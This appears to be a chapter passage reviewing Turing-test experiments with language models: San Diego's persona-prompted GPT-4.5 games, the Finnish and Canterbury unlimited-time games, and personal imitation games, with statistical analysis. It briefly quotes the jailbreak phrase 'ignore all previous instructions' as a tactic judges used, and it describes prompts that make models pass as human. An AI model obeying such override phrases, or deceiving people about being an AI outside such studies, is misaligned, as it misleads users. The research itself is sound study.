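The computer scientist Peter Turney showed that a program could get some of these associations from text alone. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), he used a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. He counted how many of the pages mentioning both "teddy" and "bear" had a capitalised word starting with "Flu" within ten words of "bear". He made similar counts for a glamorous actress and for an accountant in a film, another of French's examples, and converted the results to a scale from 1 to 10.

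| Who or what is called Flugly | Pages searched | Pages with a "Flu" name nearby | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glamorous actress | 12,216 | 1 | 1 |
| Accountant in a film | 21,682 | 4 | 2 |
| Child's teddy bear | 508,833 | 421 | 10 |

The order agrees with French's own intuitions, though he thought the name suited the accountant rather well. The evidence is weak because the actress's rating rests on a single page. Turney also wrote each search by hand, although he fixed the method beforehand and allowed himself only one attempt per question. Still, the result counts against French's claim that a machine would need to have lived a human life to answer such questions. People's associations with teddy bears and film stars show up in what they write, and a language model can pick these up in training without anyone designing a search for each question.

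But Turney agrees with French's broader point that the test measures human-like intelligence and that a truly alien mind would fail it. A machine that had never come across teddy bears might reason very well and still give "Flugly" the wrong rating.

### Failing the test

The philosophers in French's story refuse to conclude that a machine can't fly just because it fails the seagull test. Turing conceded that the same caution applies to conversation. The significance of a failure depends on how the judge recognised the machine. Goostman's answer that a camel has between two and four legs showed a real lack of ability, but calculating too fast or having an odd opinion about an invented name does not.

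A machine may even lose because it is far better than its judges at something. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than a standard method of finding approximate solutions, unless a very large class of other hard problems is easy too. OpenAI also published a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

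The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the problem for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first reactions to the paper. She could not read it without an AI's help, said it felt like the work of someone on psychedelics, and called the new construction at its centre "alien craziness". A judge who asked two hidden witnesses to prove the conjecture and got this paper from one of them would have known at once which was the machine.

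## Five-minute and fifteen-minute games: the San Diego experiments

Since 2023, Jones and Bergen have published results from a series of live Turing tests of language models at the University of California, San Diego. In the three-party games they reported in May 2026, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had a persona prompt, but only 36% without one. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can't pick out such a model in a short chat. Whether they are also evidence of intelligence depends largely on what the persona prompt did.

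### The two-party games that came first

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs put a two-party game online, and more than 1.5 million people played it within a month. Each chat lasted two minutes. Players had 20 seconds to write a message of up to 100 characters, so most chats had four or five messages from each side. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games, recognising people 73% of the time and bots 60% of the time.

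The company gave its bots names, jobs, life stories and spelling mistakes, and fed them local news and weather reports. Some bots left the chat when a player was offensive. Players took rudeness as a sign of a human. They identified foul-mouthed bots only 52% of the time, but recognised people who used rude language 87% of the time. Many people pretended to be bots for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases humans typed.

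In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) thought two-minute games were too short for probing questions. Each player was both judge and witness, and so spent part of the time trying to show they were human. There was also no weak program for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the bots were convincing or the players were careless.

The San Diego researchers ran the games on their own public website, where a judge had up to five minutes with a single witness. They tried 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and analysed 4,730 games. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with the best prompt, which described a sassy young person who typed mostly in lower case, misspelt words, was bad at maths and freely admitted to not knowing things. The rate was 21% with one of AI21's prompts and 6% with the worst prompt, though the 6% figure rests on only 18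 games. Judges took ELIZA for a person in 22% of games and correctly identified real people in 66%.

In the controlled experiment that followed, 500 paid volunteers each took part in one game. GPT-4 scored 54%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 63%. Jones and Bergen had predicted that it would do better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 scored 50%, and the difference was well within what chance could produce. They later repeated the experiment with students and a newer model, GPT-4o, using the same prompt. They report that judges judged GPT-4o to be human in 77% of these games and real people to be human in 71%.

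### The three-party games

Jones and Bergen turned to three-party games in early 2025, partly to rule out the effect of trusting or suspicious judges. They recruited 126 psychology students at San Diego, who received course credit and had an average age of 21. A second group of 158 people, with an average age of 39, came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness, with no feedback after any round.

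The judge saw two chats side by side on a split screen, one with another participant and one with a program. The judge wrote first in both, and each message could have up to 300 characters. After five minutes at most, the judge picked the human, said how confident they were and gave a reason. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median chat contained eight messages, about four of them from the judge.

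Over four rounds, each judge met GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, both with the persona prompt, one of these two models without it, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. Even the prompt without a persona included the rules of the game, recent news, and instructions explaining that the model was taking a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. The persona prompt added a character and a way of writing. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt and the two models after trying five prompts and seven models in a pilot study. They then collected new data so that a lucky score in the pilot could not inflate the results.

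| Program | Win rate, students | Win rate, online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. GPT-4o's result is weak evidence of how well that model can imitate people, because it did not receive the persona prompt in this experiment. With a similar prompt in the two-party games, it scored 77%.

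ELIZA's low score suggests that most judges were paying attention. Rahimov and colleagues are less convinced, since judges still mistook a program from the 1960s for a human in about a quarter of games. They blame the design, which included no bonus for right answers and no quiz on the instructions. People who alternate between judging and answering may also confuse the two roles, and a judge who has caught one model may look for the same signs in the next round and miss a different model.

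Careless judging could explain a score near 50%, but not GPT-4.5's 73%. Suppose that everyone who picked ELIZA was guessing. Guessers pick ELIZA half the time, so 46% of the judges must have been guessing to give it 23%. They would have picked GPT-4.5 half the time too, which accounts for 23 of its 73 percentage points. The remaining 50 points must come from the other 54% of judges, who would have picked GPT-4.5 in about 93% of their games. Careless judging moves every score towards 50%, so it would have made GPT-4.5's lead look smaller than it was.

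Careless judging raises a machine's score if that score would otherwise be below 50%. The students identified LLaMa with its persona as the machine in 55% of games, and the attentive ones may have done somewhat better.

### Tripling the time

Because five minutes is short for two conversations, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people through Prolific for 396 fifteen-minute games, which the judges could not end early. The median chat length rose to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa in 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17%).

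Among online workers, LLaMa won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the fifteen-minute games. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of two, so the nine-point drop may be chance. LLaMa's combined score in the five-minute games was also 56%, but that figure includes students, who didn't play the fifteen-minute games.

This result does fit the five-minute games, which judges could end early, because those who talked to LLaMa for longer identified it more often. The extra time may well have helped judges a little, but not enough to identify the model reliably. GPT-5's 59% can't be compared with GPT-4.5's 73% in the same way, because both the model and the time limit changed.

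Games with no time limit have produced conflicting results. Some judges nearly always identified the machine, while the Finnish judges in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) got 17 of 36 final verdicts right.

### What 89 wins in 150 games can show

A win rate from 150 games is only an estimate of the rate over many more. For GPT-5, the observed rate p is 89/150, or 0.593. Its standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary by chance between experiments of the same size, is

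√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.593 × 0.407/150) ≈ 0.040.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, so the interval for GPT-5 is about 51% to 67%. The same calculation for LLaMa's 84 wins in 151 games gives about 48% to 64%. Both intervals are probably slightly too narrow, because the formula treats the games as independent, but each participant judged two.

GPT-5's whole interval lies above 50%, though only just, so judges probably picked it more often than they picked real people. After Jones and Bergen corrected for testing several hypotheses at once, the result was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

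LLaMa's interval includes 50%. Jones and Bergen had announced before the experiment that they would count a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, provided that ELIZA's was. LLaMa met this criterion, but that does not prove that judges find it exactly as human as people, because its true win rate could be 50% or 60%. To show that two things are practically equal, researchers have to say in advance what difference is too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. If the margin were five points either way, even a machine that won exactly half of its games would need to play about 385 games.

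The lower end of the interval matters most for judging whether people can detect the machine. If LLaMa wins at least 48% of its games, online workers identify it at most 52% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. The fifteen-minute result is therefore stronger than "not significantly below 50%" suggests.

A win rate that is not significantly below 50% can mean much less in a smaller sample. LLaMa with its persona passed by this criterion among the students, winning 49 of 108 five-minute games. The interval runs from 36% to 55%, so students might be able to identify it almost two thirds of the time. GPT-4.5 without a persona won only 32 of 76 games with online workers, and even that was not significantly below 50%. Jones and Bergen do not call this a robust pass, because the same model clearly failed with the students.

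### What the judges asked

The judges mostly chatted. In 61% of the five-minute games, they made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge and reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. In 13%, judges tested whether the witness knew about its situation, such as the local weather or the layout of the game's screen. A game could fall into more than one category.

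Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random characters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions (for example, "ignore all previous instructions"). Few judges tried either approach. Questions about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least successful. Models can probably imitate such experiences easily because their training text contains many descriptions of them.

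Jones and Bergen are careful not to assume that strange remarks help judges identify a model. Models may respond poorly to such remarks because they are unlike most conversations in the training text, or sharper judges may be more likely to make them. The same problem arose in their two-party experiment, where judges who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but many had probably noticed something before they made the accusation. To find out whether a question works, experimenters would have to tell randomly chosen judges to ask it.

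Another reason not to turn these results into advice is that a question that exposes one model may not expose the next. In the two-party experiment, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, one of the better results. About a year later, in the three-party games, such questions were among the worst, though the models and the form of the game had both changed.

Students caught the programs more often than online workers did. The students asked more questions about logic and maths, but this can't fully explain the difference, because they were more accurate than the online workers with every approach except one. Having more in common with the human witness may have helped, since they could ask about the latest slang or places to eat on campus. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a consistent difference in either group.

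When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned how the witness wrote (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Some gave only a feeling as their reason. Judges tended to be most accurate when they cited the way a witness handled questions or a gap in its knowledge. One judge correctly picked the human because that witness didn't know something that "any AI should know".

### How a machine can seem more human than people

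GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses by a wide margin. This is possible in a test of who is human because, as Jones and Bergen point out, people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger. Suppose a judge could rank 100 people by how human they seemed, and a machine seemed more human than 73 of them. The machine would win 73% of its games against people picked at random from the 100. A person who ranked just above those 73 would win about as often, and nobody would conclude that this person was something other than human.

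Judges' expectations of machines matter just as much. Some judges who picked ELIZA as the human said that it was sarcastic, or that an AI wouldn't be so rude. They reasoned sensibly from a mistaken idea of how programs behave. ELIZA probably benefited from being so unlike the polite, helpful chatbots people use every day, and the persona prompt gave GPT-4.5 a similar advantage.

This might also explain why the persona did better with the online workers than with the students. The prompt described a slangy young introvert, while the human witnesses among the online workers were 39 on average. The persona was unlike a typical participant in that group, but it was also unlike what people expect of an AI. The students, who were close to the persona's age, may have been better at noticing slang that was slightly off.

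If this is right, the results could change even if the models stay the same. Once people learn that programs can be curt, misspell words and use slang, they will stop treating those habits as signs of a person. A different kind of judge might also have different expectations. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses GPT-4 and GPT-5 as judges alongside people.

### Is the persona just a trick?

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares GPT-4.5's persona with Eugene Goostman. He argued in 2014 that Goostman succeeded by being childish and evasive, and that fooling people in this way had nothing to do with intelligence. He thinks much the same of GPT-4.5, which had to be coached to sound like a young introvert, and he considers its success "still in no small part about the tricks".

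Marcus's claim that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona overstates the result. Their win rates, 23% for ELIZA and 21% for GPT-4o, are too close to show which did better, and each program competed against people, not against the other.

The size of the persona's effect is not in dispute. *Who are you?* (2026) also says the results depend strongly on the prompt, but it compares GPT-4.5's 73% with the 49.7% that a different model, GPT-4, scored in a different form of the game on the 2023 website. GPT-4.5's drop from 73% with the persona to 36% without it is much better evidence, because the model, the judges and the rules stayed the same.

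Jones and Bergen reply to the criticism that every program needs instructions from people, and that ELIZA's script consists of little else. They add that a model without any prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave like the persona all the time, so that it needed no special prompt. Their most interesting reply is that in the three-party form, a model wins only if the judge finds it more convincing than a real person in the other window. They conclude that superficial tricks alone can't make a model win, though superficial faults can make it lose.

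The three-party form makes these results much stronger than Goostman's. Only two of Goostman's ten judges clearly preferred it to the person, while GPT-4.5 with its persona won 185 of 254 games in which the judge had to choose between it and a person.

But tricks can sometimes fool a judge. Colby's psychiatrists could not pick out the version of PARRY that replied at random, even with a real patient's transcript for comparison. If both witnesses make acceptable small talk, a judge has little besides style to go on, and a few misspelt words may decide the game. The human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Testing this would show how much of the model's lead came from the character.

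Another way to test the criticism is to give a persona to weaker models, which should also do well if the persona alone is enough. Rahimov and colleagues used a very small model in their two-window games, with about one billion parameters against LLaMa's 405 billion. A persona raised its wins from 2 games in 29 to 9 in 31, but judges still identified it 71% of the time. Their judges could also earn a bonus, which may have made them more careful than the judges in San Diego.

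The San Diego experiments give mixed evidence on whether more capable models do better. On the 2023 website, the prompt that got GPT-4 judged human in about 50% of games did so for GPT-3.5 in only 14%, although GPT-3.5 played just 28 games with it. In the controlled experiment that followed, which used an adapted version of the same prompt, the rates were 54% for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-3.5. A model evidently needs some ability to play the part well, but beyond that a more capable model may gain little.

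Goostman's persona and GPT-4.5's also hide different things. Goostman's excused wrong answers and odd replies, which were often the best the program could do. GPT-4.5 is recognizable as a machine largely because it writes too well and knows too much, and its persona hides this. The persona can also hide real weaknesses. If a judge sets a logic puzzle and the witness types that it can't be bothered, the judge can't know whether the model could have solved it.

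Marcus is right that much of the models' success came from the persona prompt, which people wrote. Bergen himself says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. Given the same goal without a persona, they mostly failed to find a convincing way of writing by themselves.

### Intelligence or humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness and is at best indirect evidence of intelligence. The effect of the persona strongly supports this view. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with and without the persona, but it won twice as often with it. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it is far more capable by almost any other standard.

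They think the test may have worked differently in 1950. A machine then would have given itself away by its lack of intelligence, so it was natural for Turing to imagine questions about chess and arithmetic. Computers now do these better than most people, and judges look for humour, personality and mistakes instead. According to UC San Diego, Bergen said that the models won because they made the sort of mistakes a person would make, and that this was probably not the intelligence Turing had in mind.

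Ability still played some part. To win a fifteen-minute game, a model has to make sense of about eleven unpredictable messages and reply to them in character. ELIZA can't do this, and no prompt would help it. But the win rate does not show how much of a model's success comes from this ability and how much from a well-chosen typing style.

It also matters how hard the judges try. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". An ordinary person chatting pleasantly with a program may well accept it as intelligent, whereas an expert looking for particular weaknesses may not. The San Diego games were mostly friendly conversation, with small talk in 61% of games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Marcus objects that a program which fools many people for a few minutes might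 not fool a trained judge for hours. He was responding to an early version of the paper, before the fifteen-minute games were added, but the longer games don't settle the matter because the judges were still members of the public. Jones and Bergen propose trying expert judges, rewards, practice with feedback and games of an hour or more.

Whether people can tell who is writing is a separate question, and a test of it should measure humanlikeness. The judges in San Diego knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine, and their only task was to find it. Someone who chats with a stranger online usually has no such warning and no second conversation with a real person to compare. Jones and Bergen therefore expect people to be easier to fool outside the laboratory.

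## Games without a time limit: Canterbury and Finland

The judges in San Diego had to stop after five or fifteen minutes. Two other research teams ran three-party games in which judges could continue as long as they liked, and got very different results. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 36 of 37 judges identified the machine, while in Finland 17 of 36 did.

### Two opposite results

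In the Canterbury experiment, Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's man-woman game. They held the games in controlled rooms and used GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in late 2023. Games against the model lasted 14 minutes on average, and only one of 37 judges mistook the model for the human. With only 37 judges, the true rate of correct verdicts could be anywhere from about 86% to almost 100%.

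In the man-woman game, the judges took longer, 24 minutes on average, and only 16 of 37 were right, so the men fooled them in 21 games. To meet Turing's criterion, GPT-4-Turbo had to fool the judges about as often, but it fooled them in only one game. Even Turing's more lenient forecast would have required about 11.

The man-woman game also suggests that the judges had no special talent for detecting impostors. They gave 16 right answers out of 37, a result that guessing could easily produce. They identified the model because its replies contained clues that the men's did not.

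Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen, of the universities of Helsinki and Tampere, wrongly predicted that Finnish judges would catch the machine too. They had registered the prediction in advance, and *Cultural Competence in Context* gives several reasons for it. Models probably see far less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Finns also use AI a great deal, so they might recognise its style. In an earlier imitation game between groups of people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

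Their 36 participants played online in May 2026, each as judge and witness at the same time. The judge typed a question, which went to another participant and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both answers appeared on the screen together. The judge then picked the human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and wrote a reason. After at least three such rounds, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

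To create the model's character, the researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The prompt it wrote describes a Finnish student or working adult, aged 18 to 35, who wants to seem ordinary rather than intelligent. This person hesitates, forgets details and is sometimes sarcastic. The prompt also warns against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement.

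This weakens Marcus's complaint that models succeed because people coach them, since the model wrote most of the coaching. It also counts against Bergen's suggestion that models may be less able to work out how to appear human. But people still supplied the goal and added an instruction about answer length that may have helped the model a great deal.

### The identification ratio

Segersven and Henttonen score their game with the identification ratio:

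identification ratio = (right verdicts − wrong verdicts) / all verdicts

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, −1 if every judge is wrong, and about 0 if they all guess. Judges who gave their choice the lowest confidence rating count as undecided, so they are included only in the denominator. For the final verdicts in Finland, the ratio is (17 − 16)/36, or about 0.03. For Canterbury, where the judges gave 36 right verdicts and one wrong one, it would be 0.95.

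The measure comes from sociologists who study whether a member of one group can pass as a member of another. In a game described in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, the sociologist Harry Collins tried to pass as a physicist who works on gravitational waves, a field he had studied for years as an outsider. He and a real physicist answered the same seven technical but non-mathematical questions by email. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell which set was the physicist's, and two took Collins for the physicist. The ratio is (0 − 2)/9, or −0.22.

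Most of Collins's judges said they didn't know, while most of the Finnish judges made a choice and were wrong about half the time. Either result can produce a low ratio, so it helps to look at the three counts as well.

A ratio from 36 judges is also a rough estimate. The standard deviation of the Finnish final verdicts is 0.97, which is large because nearly every judge scored either 1 or −1. The standard error is

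0.97/√36 ≈ 0.16.

For a sample of 36, a 95% interval extends about 2.03 standard errors on either side, so it runs from −0.30 to 0.36. If every judge had to choose, a ratio of r would mean that (1 + r)/2 of them were right, so the interval corresponds to judges being right between 35% and 68% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with Finnish judges identifying this model in two games out of three.

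Suppose judges would be right 60% of the time over many games. In an experiment with 36 judges, the result would differ significantly from chance only if at least 24 were right, which would happen about one time in four. The other three times, the researchers would announce that the model had passed. Even if the judges' true rate were 70%, the result would not be significant about one time in four. To detect a rate of 60% in four experiments out of five, the researchers would need nearly 200 judges.

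Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that a model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, a standard much like Jones and Bergen's. It is fair to say that the judges could not reliably identify GPT-5.2, but the result does not show that they had no ability to do so.

The verdicts after each question add some precision, because each judge gave about five of them. Of these 178 verdicts, 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. Segersven and Henttonen calculated a ratio for each judge, and the average was −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.53 and an interval for the average of about −0.21 to 0.15. Judges evidently could not tell much from a single question and its two answers.

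However, chance can't explain the difference between the two countries. Finland's most favourable rate is 68%, and Canterbury's least favourable rate is 86%.

### How the Finnish judges went wrong

Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 verdicts by the kind of evidence each judge relied on. They determined this mainly from the reason the judge gave, regardless of the question's topic.

| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
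|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or presumed strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| The physical world and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half of the judges based their first verdict on language, which was the worst basis to choose. Sixteen judges wrote that one of the answers sounded like spoken Finnish, and they always took this as a sign of a person. Of the 23 verdicts that gave this reason, two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided.

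In one exchange, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves. One witness advised worrying less about what others think, and used "mee", a colloquial form of a Finnish verb. The other advised taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge wrongly picked the first as human because of "mee" and a missing comma. Segersven and Henttonen point out that the second answer gave more specific advice, but the judge ignored the content. They present the exchange as representative of how judges erred by relying on language.

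The judges had some reason for their rule. In earlier games between groups of people, language was consistently the most accurate basis for a verdict, because outsiders got the local way of speaking slightly wrong. But GPT-5.2 could write colloquial Finnish on request, and its prompt asked for everyday expressions. The human witnesses had no such instruction, and some people write more formally when they answer questions for a university study.

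Without the 58 verdicts based on language, the ratio for the remaining 120 would be about 0.13. So the judges did notice some real differences, but their misleading habit of judging by language cancelled out the benefit. People can unlearn a habit, so this is a different problem from having no differences to notice. Segersven and Mannila (2025) proposed a similar game, the Competence Imitation Game, partly to teach people about AI.

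Questions aimed at what models can or can't do had the best ratio, 0.29, but that figure is based on only 24 verdicts and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.059). The sorting was also fairly uncertain, since the two people who independently classified every verdict at first disagreed about 69 of the 178. Judges also chose their own approach, so better judges may simply have preferred technical questions, a problem that also affects the San Diego figures.

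The judges did not seem to know which approaches worked. Looking for signs of a personal self helped slightly, but judges who had done so at least once were less confident in their final verdicts than those who had not.

### Why the results differ

Having plenty of time is a poor explanation for the Canterbury judges' success. The Finnish judges took at least twice as long as the average Canterbury judge and did much worse. Canterbury's 14 minutes is also close to the length of the longer San Diego games, in which Jones and Bergen's judges mostly picked GPT-5 as the human.

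The difference in models is a more promising explanation, because language models improved a great deal in the roughly two years between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-5.2. But older models can also fool people. In San Diego's two-party games, judges accepted GPT-4 as human about half the time and GPT-4o about three quarters of the time, as long as it had the right persona. Although Canterbury's three-party form is harder for a machine, GPT-4-Turbo's age alone probably doesn't explain why it fooled only one judge in 37.

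The prompts also differed. GPT-4-Turbo's prompt told it to make frequent grammatical errors and to deny being a robot in a single sentence. These instructions could easily backfire, for example if the errors were too regular or the denial always had the same form. The Finnish prompt asked for occasional hesitations and told the model which habits of an AI assistant to avoid. In San Diego, the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so the choice of prompt can matter a lot. Neither the Canterbury nor the Finnish team compared prompts in the same game, so the size of the effect in their experiments is unknown.

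The Finnish game also removed clues that judges elsewhere could use. The judge saw both answers at the same time, so they couldn't use reply speed to identify the machine. The software also measured the human's answer and told the model to write one of about the same length. In an ordinary chat, the model would have to guess how much a person would write. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the model, and suggest running the game with and without the instruction. But the instruction also stops judges from winning on length, which has little to do with the Finnish culture the experiment was meant to test.

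An Italian experiment shows that message length can help distinguish programs from people. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues placed 17 people and 19 programs based on language models in chat rooms of four. Everyone in a room talked for three minutes and then judged which of the others were human. People wrote 5.3 words per message on average. The programs' messages were more than three times as long, and each program sent about 3.5 times as many. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes.

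Di Maio and colleagues report that the human judges were 72% accurate. They compare this with 12.5% for guessing because, they say, an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. But their other figures fit a simpler count, in which the verdict on each participant is scored separately. The judges recognised 66% of the humans, and half of the participants they called human were machines. If 28 out of 100 verdicts concerned a human, the judges would recognise 18 humans, miss ten and wrongly accept 18 machines. They would then be right in 72 cases, the same number as somebody who called every participant a machine.

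The better evidence on this point is that the judges called two thirds of the humans human, but only about a quarter of the machines, so they could tell the difference to some extent after three minutes in a crowded chat. The models were small, with at most about 20 billion parameters, and they talked too much, which judges can notice without hours of conversation.

The Finnish participants also had more to do than judges in most experiments, because they answered questions in one conversation while judging another and had to write down a reason for every verdict. This may be why they asked only about five questions on average, with a range of three to 13, even though every game lasted at least half an hour. In San Diego, a typical judge sent each witness about 11 messages in the fifteen-minute games and about four in the five-minute games. The Finnish games were therefore closer to the five-minute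 games in how much the judges could learn.

The most likely explanation is a combination of a better model, a better prompt and a format that hid the speed and length of the model's replies. Time seems the least important of the differences. To settle this, someone would have to test both models in the same rooms with the same judges, changing one thing at a time.

### What a longer game can add

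Temtsin and colleagues found that the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only one judge was wrong about the machine, so the games against it could hardly have shown a connection. The judges also decided when to stop. A judge who spots the machine at once has no reason to continue, while one who can't decide may go on for half an hour and still be wrong. In Canterbury, the man-woman games were longer and the judges were less accurate in them, but this doesn't show that the extra minutes made the judges worse.

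To find out how time affects the result, experimenters have to set the time limit themselves, as Jones and Bergen did when they tripled it. A simple calculation shows what they might expect. Suppose that each answer points the judge towards the right witness 55% of the time, independently of the others, and that the judge goes with the majority at the end. Now suppose instead that the judge relies on a misleading sign, such as slang, so that each answer points to the right witness only 45% of the time.

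| Questions to each witness | Right verdicts if each answer points the right way 55% of the time | Right verdicts if it does so 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 175 | 91% | 9% |

Going from five questions to 11 makes little difference, so modestly extending a short game might easily show no effect. With 175 questions, even a very weak sign becomes almost decisive. A judge could send that many messages in two hours at the pace of the fifteen-minute games in San Diego.

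But a long game helps only if the judge looks for signs that distinguish machines from people. A judge with a mistaken idea of how machines write will collect more evidence for the wrong answer and probably grow more certain of it. The Finnish judges used both reliable and unreliable signs, and their final ratio of 0.03 was hardly better than the −0.02 for all verdicts after single questions.

Real answers are not independent, either. A judge who has decided after two questions that one witness is human will tend to interpret later answers to fit that decision. But a long conversation can reveal things that no single answer can, such as a contradiction between the fifth answer and the fiftieth. Finnish judges based only nine verdicts on earlier parts of the conversation, unsurprisingly, since most conversations contained about five questions.

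### Judges who share a culture or know the person

Longer games give judges more chances to use what they know, so their knowledge also matters. In the sociologists' version of the game, the judge belongs to the group the impostor claims to belong to, and can ask about things that outsiders rarely write down. Physicists judged Collins, and Finns judged GPT-5.2.

Rock climbers seem to have had some success in telling a machine from a person. *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) reports a Turing test about climbing. According to the summary in *Cultural Competence in Context*, the model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about physical experiences such as fear or about the discipline of training.

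This seems to conflict with the San Diego results, where questions about human experiences were among the least successful. The difference may be how specialised the experience is. Far fewer people have written about what goes through their mind when a hold starts to slip than about being in love, and a climber will notice if an answer is slightly off. But the Finnish judges gained nothing by relying on the senses and the physical world, and the model in the climbing game may not have been as good as GPT-5.2. Insiders' advantage could therefore disappear as models improve.

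Sharing a culture can also mislead judges, as "mee" shows. The Finnish judges knew how Finns talk but had an outdated idea of how a machine writes, so they drew the wrong conclusion when they recognised spoken Finnish. A foreigner would have been worse at recognising it but would not have made that mistake. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that judges need to know both how people in the culture talk and how machines write.

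A friend has more specific knowledge of a person than someone who only shares their culture. *Who are you?*, by a team at the University of Illinois, presents the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge must tell a person they know from someone imitating that person. All three type in one chat room for up to ten minutes about a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

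The team first had ten groups of three friends or acquaintances play the game without a machine. The judge and the real person shared $10 if the judge was right, and the impostor took all of it if the judge was wrong. Judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, which could well be guessing. The judge knew how the real person wrote, but so did the impostor. The judge was wrong in all three rounds in the group whose members felt closest to one another, but right in every round in the next two closest groups. These are too few rounds to show a pattern, but they fit the idea that closeness can help either side.

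The researchers then built a machine to impersonate the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, and could look up passages from an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received over about ten years. They also gave it his personality scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. His friends were the judges, and nobody told them that a machine was taking part.

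When the machine competed with a friend who was imitating the author, the judge mistook the machine for the author in seven of ten rounds. When it competed with the author himself, the judge picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither result is clearly different from guessing, and the confidence interval for the second runs from 43% to 82%. In the rounds he played, the author had to hold two conversations at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

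The team had also run the game with human impostors, which allows the kind of comparison Turing wanted. People fooled the judge in 13 of 30 rounds (43%), and the machine in 7 of 20 (35%). The two sets of rounds had different judges and the samples are small, so the results show only that the machine was not hopelessly worse than a friend.

The judges who identified the machine often said that it exaggerated the author's habits. It opened three messages in the same format with "Yo bruh", and used one of his favourite expressions too early. One friend told the team that the author would have answered back when called incompetent. Another recognised the real author by a reference to New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. A stranger could not have noticed these clues. Still, only six of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI.

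The rules kept the friends from using their greatest advantage, their personal knowledge of the author. They could not ask what they had given him for his last birthday, because one such question could end the game. *Who are you?* describes an earlier project, the Individual Turing Test, that gives better evidence that knowing the person helps. A volunteer's acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to give them. The machine's imitations failed to fool the acquaintances but did much better with strangers.

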